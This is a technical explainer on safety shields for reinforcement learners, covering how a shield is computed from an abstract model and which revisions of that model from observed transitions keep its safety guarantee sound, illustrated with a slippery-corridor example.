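# Refining a shield's abstract model from a reinforcement learner's experience

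## What does a shield's model do, and why change it from experience?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. Over many episodes it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and on a real drone or car those mistakes can do damage. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for every crash, but this only discourages crashes and does not rule them out, during training or afterwards.

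A shield is a component that blocks the agent's unsafe actions. Which actions it blocks depends on a specification, which states exactly what must never happen, and a model of the environment, which is usually much simpler than the environment itself. Researchers usually fix both in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, provides software that computes the shield once, offline, and then masks unsafe actions at every training step. Other work revises the model while the agent acts, using the transitions the agent observes. The benefits and risks of revising the model depend on how the shield is computed from it.

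Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are controllers and other programs that respond continuously to their inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the construction to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, keeps the same basic construction and also covers shields that tolerate a small, bounded risk.

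### Environment, specification and abstraction map

The standard mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a start state s₀, a set of actions A and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the environment from s to s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The states in S describe the environment in full detail and are called concrete states.

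In a small example, an agent stands in a corridor at one of the positions 0 to 7, and there is a hole at 8. "Retreat" moves the agent one position left, except at 0, where it stays put. "Advance" moves it one position right, but it may slide two because the floor is slippery. Advancing from 7 always ends in the hole.

If a behaviour violates a safety specification, some finite beginning of that behaviour already violates it. Alshiekh and colleagues write specifications in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences ("always", "at the next step"), and translate them into an automaton with finitely many states, some of which count as safe. At each step the automaton reads an observation of the environment and the agent's action, then changes state based on both. A behaviour satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves its safe states. The corridor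 needs only two automaton states, standing and fallen. Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. It needs more states because its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to count the seconds since the last switch.

Much of the MDP has no bearing on safety, so a shield can leave it out. An abstraction map assigns each concrete state to an abstract state, a group of concrete states that the model treats as one. In the corridor, the map pairs the positions as {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6,7}, and gives the hole a separate abstract state. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the concrete state holds the car's position and heading, but the shield uses only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem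 and colleagues, 2020) models a road junction where the number of waiting cars has no upper limit, and groups together all counts beyond a cut-off. In a continuous state space, each cell of a grid can serve as an abstract state, as in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023). By a theorem in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a shield for the cells is also a shield for the original system when applied to the cell that contains the current state.

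For such a transfer to work, the abstract model must leave nothing out. Write Post(x, a) for the set of abstract states that the model lists as possible successors of abstract state x under action a. Whenever a can move some concrete state in x to some concrete state in y, then y has to be in Post(x, a). A model that meets this condition everywhere is an over-approximation. It may contain extra transitions that never happen. It also drops the probabilities and keeps only the difference between possible and impossible. For the corridor it looks like this:

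| Abstract state | "retreat" may lead to | "advance" may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| {0,1} | {0,1} | {0,1}, {2,3} |
| {2,3} | {0,1}, {2,3} | {2,3}, {4,5} |
| {4,5} | {2,3}, {4,5} | {4,5}, {6,7} |
| {6,7} | {4,5}, {6,7} | {6,7}, hole |

### How a program computes the shield

The computation treats the environment as an opponent in order to cover every outcome the model allows, however unlikely. In this safety game, the agent picks an action, the environment picks any successor in Post(x, a), and the agent wins if play never reaches a violation. When the specification needs memory, each position in the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model. The game for the water tank has 602 such positions.

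The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. A program finds it by working backwards:

1. Start with all positions that are not themselves violations.
2. Remove every position in which each available action has at least one successor outside the current set. From there the environment can force a violation, whichever action the agent picks.
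3. Repeat step 2, because a removal can leave other positions without a safe action. Stop when a round removes nothing. What remains is the winning region W.
4. In every position x of W, permit the actions a for which all of Post(x, a) lies in W, and block the rest.

Every round except the last removes at least one position, so the procedure ends. Könighofer and colleagues state that its running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

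In the corridor, retreating is safe everywhere, so all four pairs survive and form W. Step 4 permits both actions in the first three pairs and blocks "advance" throughout {6,7}, where it may lead into the hole. To see how a removal can spread, suppose the last two positions were so slick that an agent there could not retreat. Then {6,7} would have only "advance" left, and the first round would remove the pair. Step 4 would then also block "advance" in {4,5}, three or four positions short of the hole.

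The water tank's shield also blocks actions that could cause a failure seconds later. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for three seconds, so opening it at level 94 could bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93. The outflow is at most 1 litre a second, so closing the valve at level 3 could empty the tank before the valve may open again, and the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

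The shield's guarantee holds in the real environment by induction. If the agent is in W now, it has at least one permitted action. Whichever permitted action it takes, the real next state lies in one of the abstract states in Post(x, a), because the model is an over-approximation, and all of those states are in W. So the agent is in W again. The argument requires only that the model's Post omit no real transition, and every revision of the model bears on that requirement.

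Alshiekh and colleagues prove a second property, which they call minimal interference. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some MDP, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would create a non-zero probability of a violation no matter what the learner did later. The shield therefore blocks only what it must to guarantee safety in every environment the model covers, and making it more permissive without giving up that guarantee requires changing the model.

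### Filtering before or after the agent chooses

A shield can enter the learning process at two points. A pre-shield ("preemptive" in the 2017 paper) gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Könighofer and colleagues note that this is simple to integrate when the learning algorithm already has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do. A post-shield ("post-posed") replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that takes no account of the shield. However, it makes the learning signal harder to interpret, because the reward after a replacement results from the replacement action, not the one the agent chose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield executed.

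Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving the rejected action either a punishment or the reward its replacement earned. The shield then has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first one it permits. In a 15-by-9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the optimal path. Both placements of the shield use the same winning region, so an error in the model harms both.

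### What a coarse model costs

If the floor is slippery, blocking "advance" in {6,7} is right at both positions, because advancing from 7 always ends in the hole and advancing from 6 does if the agent slips. Now suppose slips are impossible and the engineer included them in the model out of caution. Advancing from 6 then leads to 7, where the agent can still retreat, so the block at 6 is unnecessary and the shield is conservative there. If the task gives a reward at 7, the agent can never collect it, because the shield doesn't let it go past 6. The agent also never gets to record what advancing from 6 does.

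The shield permits "advance" at 6 only if the model both drops the slips and splits {6,7} into {6} and {7}. Without the split, 6 and 7 share an abstract state, and 7 still reaches the hole by an ordinary step, so removing the slips leaves the table above unchanged. If the state is split but the slips remain, the model still lets the agent slide from 6 to 8.

The adversarial game is also conservative because it treats a one-in-a-million slip like a certain one. Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities in the model. Könighofer and colleagues count an action as safe if the agent can then keep the probability of a violation within h steps at or below a threshold ε. They use a finite horizon h because a small risk that recurs forever becomes a certainty. Suppose the agent slips with probability p. In a model that keeps 6 and 7 apart, the smallest risk of advancing from 6 is p, since an agent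 that lands on 7 can retreat. A shield with ε = 0.05 permits the move when p is 0.05 or less. The threshold applies separately at each step, so an agent that repeatedly takes permitted risks can exceed it overall.

In one of their simulations, a drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind displaces it. With the strictest shield (ε = 0), the drone took the long way around the buildings. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield. So needless caution can reduce the reward, at least in a small grid. But the shield used the true wind probabilities, which a designer seldom knows.

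### The loop, and five ways to revise a model

Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable. In their grid worlds the abstraction was exact, so the clean safety record there is no evidence about rougher models. Eight years on, Könighofer and colleagues still list how to obtain a reliable world model among the open challenges. The agent, meanwhile, produces evidence about the environment with every step it takes. Methods that use this evidence share one loop:

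1. The agent acts under the current shield.
2. A program records the transitions: state, action, next state.
3. At intervals, the program revises the model in the light of the record.
4. It recomputes the shield from the revised model, puts it in place of the old one, and the agent carries on.

Pranger and colleagues ran an early version on traffic lights, where the shield guards against long queues rather than accidents. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues count how often each transition occurs and, by default, recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

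These loops can start with a permissive shield or a conservative one. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single-state model, in which every action leads back to the same state, and a shield that permits everything. The agent therefore has to encounter a danger before the shield can block it. Brorholt and colleagues start out knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are, and by default they assume the worst about those probabilities. Their first shield is very conservative, and it becomes more permissive as they collect data.

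Step 3 covers five different operations. Adding gives the model something it lacks. For example, if the agent in the corridor ever slid three positions, from 3 to 6, the model would need a new transition from {2,3} to {6,7}. Pruning deletes a transition, a state or a whole candidate model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, permits only actions that are safe in all of them, and discards a candidate once an observed transition contradicts it. In the corridor, seeing "advance" move the agent one position would rule out a candidate in which it always moves the agent two. Deleting a transition only because nobody has seen it yet is riskier.

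Splitting divides an abstract state that is too coarse, as with {6,7}. Pranger and colleagues do something similar when the junction visits states that their cut-off had lumped together. Merging instead combines histories into one abstract state. Tappler and colleagues arrange all the recorded histories in a tree and merge two histories if what followed them is statistically alike. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also merges histories, but models the environment without probabilities. Tightening leaves the graph unchanged and narrows the range of probabilities that the data still allow, as Brorholt and colleagues do in their default setting.

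Such a loop deserves trust only if its revisions are sound, meaning that every behaviour the recomputed shield permits still meets the specification in the real environment. For shields computed from the safety game, the induction shows that a revision is sound if the revised model is still an over-approximation. For learned probabilistic models, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) makes provable safety depend on formal guarantees about the model's accuracy.

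If an unsound revision leaves out a transition, the same algorithm still computes a shield, and nothing in that shield shows that the transition is missing. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which shields built from point estimates, single best guesses of each probability, can violate safety.

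## Which changes to the model can observed transitions justify?

Adding a transition to the model or splitting one of its abstract states cannot make a sound shield unsound, but deleting a transition can. Deletion is also the only one of these changes that lets the agent do more, so making the shield more permissive requires justifying a deletion, and the agent's observations alone cannot justify one.

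### The soundness condition

Write α(s) for the abstract state that contains the concrete state s. The shield's guarantee rests on three properties of the model:

1. Over-approximation: if the model offers action a in α(s) and P(s, a, s′) > 0, then α(s′) is in Post(α(s), a).
2. Availability: if the model offers action a in an abstract state, the agent can take a in every concrete state that belongs to it.
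3. Labelling: no abstract state mixes violations with safe concrete states.

The corridor's table has already shown over-approximation. Availability is easy to overlook there because both actions are available everywhere. Suppose the agent could retreat from 6 but not from 7, and the model still listed "retreat" as available throughout {6,7}. Then {6,7} would stay in the winning region, and the shield would permit an agent on 7 to retreat when it could not.

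An environment transition belongs in the model if at least one concrete state in the abstract state can make it, but an agent's action belongs only if every concrete state there allows it. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003), in *Counterexample-guided Control*, built a method for synthesising controllers on abstractions of this kind. Dahrendorf (2008), in *Summary*, a seminar paper on their method, states the rule in terms of sets. In each abstract state, the agent has the intersection of the moves available in the concrete states, and the environment has the union.

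With these properties, the induction behind the shield's guarantee extends to any strategy that wins the abstract game, including every strategy that stays within the shield's permitted actions. In each real state s, the agent looks up α(s) and takes the action that the strategy picks there. Availability ensures that the agent can take this action. Over-approximation ensures that every real step corresponds to a legal move in the abstract game, so the abstract states along the run contain no violation. Labelling ensures that the real run contains none either. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proves the same kind of result for games that also include chance, where the agent must secure a given level of reward. It keeps the random states out of the abstraction, so the probabilities stay exact.

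The shield's proof requires the model to over-approximate only the steps the agent takes, so the proof still holds if the model is missing a transition for an action the shield blocks.

Alternating simulation, an older relation between systems and their models, is slightly too weak for a shield. It requires some real action to match each abstract action, but the matching action may depend on the exact concrete state. A shield that knows only that the agent is in {6,7} cannot tell which action to choose. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) define a stricter relation for controllers that see only the abstract state. They prove that this relation is sufficient for such a controller to work, and also necessary if the model must work for any specification.

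### Adding a transition

If the model over-approximates the environment, it already contains every transition the agent will ever observe. Observing a transition that is missing from the model therefore proves that the model did not over-approximate the environment. Adding the transition fixes that omission and removes nothing, so it cannot turn an over-approximation into something less. It does not guarantee an over-approximation either, since other transitions may still be missing.

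The winning region can shrink but not grow, because the new transition gives the environment another choice and the agent none, so any strategy that wins afterwards would have won before. Often the shield does not change. The slide from 3 to 6, for example, adds a transition into {6,7}, which is in the winning region, so "advance" stays permitted in {2,3}. After a slide from 5 into the hole, however, the program adds a transition from {4,5} to the hole, and the new shield blocks "advance" at 4 as well as at 5, although nobody has seen a long slide from 4.

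In that case the program could detect the danger only after the agent fell. The correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues implies that, under their shield, no violation can happen before the environment has departed from the model. Every accident therefore comes with an observation that refutes the model, but that observation may come in the same step as the accident. For example, the agent can safely discover that long slides exist by sliding from 3 to 6, but not by sliding from 5.

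Methods that start from an almost empty model face this problem from the first step. Waga and colleagues model every untried action as leading to an extra state that counts as safe, because the shield would otherwise block all exploration. Their safety theorem applies only once the learned model abstracts the real system, and it usually does not early in training.

### Splitting and merging

To split an abstract state without risk, a program copies its transitions. Both parts receive every outgoing transition of the old state, and every transition that led to the old state now leads to both parts. For "advance" in the corridor, splitting {6,7} gives the following:

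| Part | Successors after copying | Real successors if slips happen | Real successors if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| {6} | {6}, {7}, hole | {7}, hole | {7} |
| {7} | {6}, {7}, hole | hole | hole |

The copied lists contain all the real successors on either kind of floor, so the condition still holds. But the shield is no more permissive than before, because each part has the same options as the whole had and so belongs to the winning region if the whole did. The shield still blocks "advance" at 6 until the program deletes the transition from {6} to the hole.

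The copied list for {6} also wrongly contains {6} itself, since advancing always moves the agent. Deleting that entry would be correct but would not change what the shield permits, because the shield permits an action when all its listed successors lie in the winning region, and {6} already lies there. Only deleting transitions that lead out of the winning region can loosen a shield, and these are also the only transitions whose mistaken deletion can lead to an accident. A program can leave every other superfluous transition in place without restricting the agent.

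Merging two abstract states is also safe if the merged state has all the transitions of both and only the actions that both offer. The shield may become more conservative. For example, once {4,5} and {6,7} are merged, it blocks "advance" from 4 onwards. This argument assumes that both states' lists of transitions were complete. When a program merges recorded histories, as Waga and colleagues do, the lists contain only what the agent has seen, so their union can be incomplete too.

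### What a hundred clean trials prove

Suppose the program has split {6,7} and the agent has advanced from 6 a hundred times, landing on 7 each time. This record doesn't justify deleting the transition to the hole, because no finite number of trials without a slip excludes every positive slip rate. If the slip rate is one in a hundred, the probability of a hundred steps without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the slip rate is one in a million, such a record is almost certain.

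Alshiekh and colleagues rely on the same fact to prove minimal interference. In the environment they construct for the proof, all successors the abstraction allows are equally likely, so that environment could have produced any finite record that fits the abstraction. So as long as the model includes the slip, a shield with an absolute guarantee has to account for it.

Statistics can still put a limit on the slip rate. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, n clean trials in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

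p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 100, the bound is about 2.95%. By definition, an agent facing this risk at each step has a 5% chance of completing a hundred steps without falling, so over another hundred steps it would have a 95% chance of falling at least once. On this evidence, a probabilistic shield with a 5% threshold could permit the move, but a shield computed from the safety game could not.

To certify a slip rate below 0.1% at the same confidence, the agent needs about 3,000 trials without a fall. It is unlikely to get them unless the true rate is far below 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the agent has a 95% chance of falling at least once during the trials. At 0.01%, it completes them without a fall about 74% of the time. The agent also can't record any trials at 6 until somebody switches off or relaxes the shield.

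Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, make this kind of statistical guarantee part of the definition of an abstraction. They replace the requirement that the model cover every concrete transition with a weaker one: for each abstract state and action, with high confidence, the listed successors must account for all but a small fraction μ of the state's members. A standard result gives the number of samples as

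M ≥ (1/μ) · ln(C/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of error and C is the number of candidate successor sets among which the program chooses. With one candidate set, μ = 0.1% and δ = 5%, M comes to just under 3,000, in line with the corridor figure. A whole model needs more. Devonport and colleagues divide δ among all combinations of abstract state and action, of which the corridor has eight. Each combination then needs about 5,100 samples with no unlisted outcome, some 41,000 in all.

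Their setting is easier than reinforcement learning. They assume that the system is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is which members of the abstract state behave differently from the sampled ones. They also assume that a program can test any concrete state, whereas a shielded agent can test only the states it reaches and the actions the shield permits. Even when the guarantee holds, it leaves up to a fraction μ unaccounted for. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of an unlisted outcome at every step, it would have about a 63% chance of meeting at least one such outcome within 1,000 steps.

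Some learning methods remove transitions without explicitly deleting them. A program that estimates the slip rate by dividing counts gets 0/100 = 0, and a shield built from that estimate treats the slip as impossible. Brorholt and colleagues rule this out in the definition of their interval MDPs, where every transition on the known list has an interval with a lower bound above zero. Data can therefore narrow the interval but never delete the transition.

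### Refinement with a complete model

Formal verification programs routinely refine abstract models, and they can delete transitions without endangering the guarantee because, unlike a reinforcement learner, they have a complete concrete model to consult. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed the standard refinement method, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, to check whether a program or other system meets its specification. A coarse abstract model often contains behaviours that violate the specification but that the system itself cannot produce. The method uses these spurious counterexamples to decide where the model needs more detail.

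Henzinger and colleagues carried the method over to control. There a counterexample is a whole strategy with which the environment defeats the agent, because a single bad path proves little when the agent could have chosen differently. For safety games, Dahrendorf describes the loop roughly as follows:

1. Solve the abstract game. If the agent wins, its strategy carries over to the concrete system and the work is done.
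2. Otherwise, write out the environment's strategy as a tree whose branches end in violations or dead ends.
3. Go through the tree from the ends of its branches to the root. At each node, keep only the concrete states from which the environment can really carry out its plan. If any are left at the root, the counterexample is genuine and the agent cannot win.
4. If none are left, split the abstract states according to what step 3 found, recompute their transitions from the concrete model, and return to step 1.

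For the transition from {6,7} to the hole, the test in step 3 checks which positions can reach the hole by advancing. In a concrete model without slips, only 7 can. The program separates 6 from 7 and recomputes the successors of {6}, which leaves only {7}. It can delete the transition from {6} to the hole because it has checked everything that can happen at 6 according to the concrete model. No agent had to take a step, and the deletion is exactly as reliable as that model. The loop always ends if the concrete model has finitely many states, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many.

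In a record of transitions, one fall from 6 shows that the danger there is genuine, but no number of trials without a fall can show that it is spurious. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, by de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, defines two kinds of transition that make this asymmetry easy to state. A may-transition exists between two abstract states if at least one member of the first can make it. A must-transition exists only if every member can. Its target may be a set of abstract states, because the members need not all end up in the same one. For instance, retreating from {6,7} leads from 6 into {4,5} and from 7 back into {6,7}, so the target of the must-transition is the set of those two abstract states.

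Refining a model in this sense means removing may-transitions and adding must-transitions. A player who can win using must-transitions, whatever may-transitions the opponent uses, can still win after any refinement. So for any objective, there are three possibilities: the agent certainly wins, the environment certainly wins, or the model is too coarse to determine the winner and could be refined either way. For example, suppose 6 has its own abstract state. Before any trial, it is unknown whether the agent can advance from 6 and remain safe. An observed fall turns the may-transition to the hole into a must-transition, so the answer is permanently "no". The answer can become "yes" only if the program removes the may-transition, which no observation can justify.

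*Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Neis, 2008) describes an algorithm by de Alfaro and Roy that builds on this division. It computes the states from which the agent must win and those from which it may win, and keeps splitting states on the border until it determines whether the agent can win from the starting position. Like the counterexample method, it calculates each split from the concrete transition function, which a reinforcement learner does not have.

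### What can license a deletion

A learner without that function needs other knowledge to replace the missing proof. Determinism is the most powerful substitute. If each action has a single possible outcome in each concrete state, one advance from 6 that avoids the hole proves that advancing from 6 never leads there. Waga and colleagues assume determinism once the environment's moves are visible. A minimum transition probability is a less demanding assumption. If any possible slip has a probability of at least 5%, 59 trials without a slip justify the deletion at 95% confidence. Brorholt and colleagues assume a known graph, which gives the correct list of transitions in advance.

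If the program starts with a finite list of candidate models, as in the work of Fulton and Platzer, it can discard any candidate that an observed transition contradicts. This is logically sound as long as the true model is on the list, and it avoids the usual difficulty of deleting something only because the program has not seen it. However, observing a step from 6 to 7 without a slip does not rule out a candidate in which the agent occasionally slips.

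Designers who can accept a small risk may use a probabilistic guarantee if the learned model is proven to be as accurate as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* requires. The safety claim then includes the confidence level.

Finally, an assumption can make transitions observed in one state evidence about another. For continuous systems, this usually means known equations or a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change between neighbouring states. In the corridor, the equivalent assumption is that the floor is equally slippery everywhere. The agent can then collect its 3,000 trials between positions 0 and 5, where a slip of two positions takes it no further than 7 and does no damage. The program can apply the result to position 6 without lifting the block there. If the floor is wetter near the hole, however, those trials are not evidence about position 6.

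## When and how should an abstract state be split?

A model that keeps one set of probabilities for a whole abstract state is accurate only if the probabilities are the same at every position in that state. If they differ, the estimates are averages that may not be correct for any position, and more data does not fix them.

### One fall rate for two positions

Suppose the corridor has no slips, so advancing from 6 always leads to 7 and advancing from 7 always ends in the hole. An agent explores a simulator without a shield, and the program records 1,000 advances from {6,7}, of which 900 start at 6 and 100 at 7. The program counts 100 falls and estimates a fall rate of 10%. The true rate is 0% from 6 and 100% from 7.

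The 10% depends on how often the agent advances from each position. Every advance from 6 puts the agent on 7, so it was there about 900 times, and it retreated 800 times and advanced 100 times. If it later starts to advance whenever it reaches 7, half of all advances from {6,7} will end in the hole, although the floor is the same. Collecting more data in the original proportions doesn't help. With 10,000 samples, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%, but 10% is still wrong at both positions. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 15% would permit "advance" at 7 even if it used the upper end of that interval.

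Researchers call this confusion of different states aliasing. It also hides how the risk of an action depends on earlier actions. In this corridor the agent enters {6,7} at 6, so its first advance there is safe and a second one immediately after is fatal. A model with a single 10% rate puts the risk of two advances in a row at 19%.

Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard definition that shows where the habits come in. The probability of moving from abstract state x to abstract state y under action a is a weighted average over the members of x:

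P̄(x, a, y) = Σ_{s in x} w(s) · Σ_{s′ in y} P(s, a, s′)

The weights w(s) add up to 1 within each abstract state. When a program estimates P̄ by counting, w(s) is the share of samples that came from s, which here is 0.9 for position 6 and 0.1 for position 7. These weights depend on the agent's policy, whereas P is a property of the environment.

### When pooling is harmless

The weights drop out of the average if all members of x have the same probability of moving to each abstract state. For all members s and t of x, every action a and every abstract state y, this requires

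Σ_{s′ in y} P(s, a, s′) = Σ_{s′ in y} P(t, a, s′)

A program can then pool the samples from all members, regardless of how the agent behaves. In verification, a partition is a probabilistic bisimulation if it meets this condition everywhere and never mixes safe states with violations.

The condition is stricter than a shield needs. In the corridor without slips, splitting until every probability is exact separates all eight positions. Position 7 must stand alone because only 7 can reach the hole in one step. Then 6 must stand alone because only 6 can reach 7 by advancing, and so on down to 0. For the safety game, two abstract states besides the hole are enough, because a model with {0,…,6} and {7} correctly blocks "advance" at 7 and permits everything else.

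### Bounding instead of averaging

Instead of a weighted average, the abstract model can use the lowest and highest rates among a state's members. For "advance" in {6,7}, this gives a fall rate interval from 0 to 1, which is wide but correct for both positions and doesn't change with the agent's behavior.

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) extends this idea from single steps to whole runs. It turns the abstract model into a game with two players and chance. In each abstract state, the first player picks one of its members, the second picks an action available there, and chance determines the next abstract state. Suppose the second player tries to minimise the probability of reaching a bad state. If the first player helps, the resulting probability is a lower bound on the lowest achievable risk, and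 if the first player opposes, it is an upper bound. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that these bounds hold for every member and that a finer partition never loosens them.

Giving the two kinds of choice to separate players makes the bounds much tighter. In a small example by Kattenbelt and colleagues, the true minimum probability is 0.15. The game bounds it between 0 and 0.5, while a model in which one player makes both kinds of choice bounds it only between 0 and 1. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a widely used verification program that includes a version of this game, also calls the merged model's bounds very loose.

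The gap between the bounds also shows where to split:

1. Compute both bounds, and note which member the first player picks in each abstract state to reach the lower bound and which to reach the upper one.
2. Where the two picks behave differently, split the abstract state into the members that behave like the first pick, those that behave like the second, and the rest.
3. Rebuild the game and repeat until the gap is smaller than a chosen error.

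If the bounds differ anywhere, the picks must differ in at least one abstract state, so the loop always finds a state to split and ends on any finite model. *MeGARA* (2014) uses the same fact to refine models that also include random waiting times.

A variant of this rule considers all the members that attain each bound instead of picking one for each. In every experiment by Kattenbelt and colleagues, the variant ended with fewer abstract states than the original rule. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, with 2,092,513 concrete states, the variant needed 855 abstract states and the original rule needed 1,720. However, the variant can be much slower. On the largest version of another protocol, it took 2,379 rounds and 7,681 seconds, while the original rule took 203 rounds and 833 seconds.

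A shield needs two changes to this method. The first is to compute bounds on risk for each action separately. In the corridor, the agent can always retreat, so the lowest achievable risk is 0 from every pair and the bounds on it agree from the start. The original loop would therefore stop before splitting anything, and the shield would keep blocking "advance" at 6. The risk of advancing from {6,7} and then playing as safely as possible has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and this gap identifies the pair as one to split.

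The other change is to the order of the choices. In the game of Kattenbelt and colleagues, the second player already knows which member of the abstract state it is in when it chooses an action. Suppose an abstract state contains two positions, and only "left" is safe at one and only "right" at the other. The game's upper bound on the risk is 0, but a shield that cannot distinguish the positions has no action that is safe at both. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* first takes the worst expected risk of each action over a set of possible distributions, and then minimises over the actions. If the set for an abstract state includes the distribution of every member, the bound holds wherever in that state the agent is.

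### Splitting where the records differ

Kattenbelt and colleagues take each member's probabilities from a complete model. A learner has to estimate them from its record, which it can do only if the record keeps the concrete states. If the record contains only "advance from {6,7}, fell", the learner can't tell whether every fall began at 7.

A program needs few samples to detect a large difference between positions. Suppose the agent has advanced from 6 eighteen times without a fall and from 7 twice with two falls. If the position made no difference, the two falls would be equally likely to be any two of the twenty advances, and the chance that both came from 7 would be 1 in 190. Small differences need many more samples. To have an 80% chance of telling a fall rate of 1% from one of 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the program needs about 760 advances from each position, which would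 include about 30 falls in total.

An unnecessary split leaves less data for each part, but the shield stays sound if both parts keep all the transitions. After a missed split, the shield still relies on an average and may permit a fatal action. A test may find no difference only because the program has too little data, so that result should not justify pooling the members. Until the program has more data, bounding over the members is the safer default.

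Reinforcement learners have split states on statistical evidence since at least 1991, when David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling published the G algorithm. It starts with a single abstract state and grows a decision tree by splitting on one bit of the agent's input at a time. For each bit, the algorithm uses a t-test to compare the rewards and estimated future values recorded with the bit on and with it off, and splits if they differ significantly. It can miss a pair of bits that matter only in combination. Andrew McCallum's U-Tree, from the mid-1990s, compares whole distributions of future reward instead of averages. It can also split on earlier observations, which lets it separate histories that end in the same observation. U-Tree stores individual transitions and sorts them into the new parts after a split.

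Dadvar and colleagues split the abstract states whose Q-values vary most. A Q-value estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a state. Each abstract state is a leaf of a "conditional abstraction tree" and covers a range of each state variable. A split divides one variable's range into equal parts. The agent first learns a policy on the current leaves. If its success rate is too low, the program holds the policy fixed for some episodes, logs the Q-values it computes, and splits the leaves where they vary most. In their four-by-four example grid, Q-values vary widely in the two quadrants that contain a pit and a goal, so the program adds detail there. On a 64-by-64 version, agents with these trees reached a success rate of 1 within 4,000 episodes, while all the methods they compared them with stayed below 0.2.

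A successor method, PEARL, addresses a weakness of this signal. Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2025), in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, note that value estimates are very unreliable early in training, when data is scarce. PEARL therefore starts with the spread of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value that the next step suggests, and gradually shifts to the spread of the values themselves:

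H = β · SD(temporal-difference errors) + (1 − β) · SD(estimated values)

Here SD is the standard deviation, and β starts at 1 and falls as training goes on. PEARL can also draw more flexible boundaries than halving ranges allows. It groups the recorded states by these signals and trains a classifier to separate the groups, so a boundary can follow the outline of an obstacle. Over 50 runs in each of four domains, this version did best, and the combined signal worked better than either part alone.

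Chapman and Kaelbling, McCallum, Dadvar and colleagues, and Nayyar and colleagues designed their splitting rules to earn reward, not to guarantee safety. The rules detect a hazard only if it affects the reward. In PEARL's test domains the agent receives a reward only at the goal, so a hazard that never stands between the agent and the goal does not cause a split. Dadvar and colleagues also report that their agents can collect more penalties early in training, because coarse states make them explore more.

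In both tree methods, the agent repeats an action until it reaches a new abstract state or the episode ends, which speeds up learning. In the corridor, this would hide the danger altogether. An agent that starts to advance at 6 would continue through 7 into the hole. Both positions would then lead to a fall, so their Q-values would hardly differ and the program would have no basis for separating them.

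### Splitting at the edge of the winning region

For a shield, a split is useful only if it separates members for which an action is safe from members for which it isn't. Such members can share an abstract state only where the shield blocks the action now, so the search can be short:

1. List the blocked actions in each abstract state of the winning region.
2. For each one, sort the recorded transitions by concrete state and mark those that left the winning region.
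3. Split where a boundary separates marked states from unmarked ones, and copy the transitions to both parts.

In the corridor, the list has one entry, "advance" in {6,7}. The split alone doesn't permit anything new, but it lets the program collect evidence about 6 and 7 separately.

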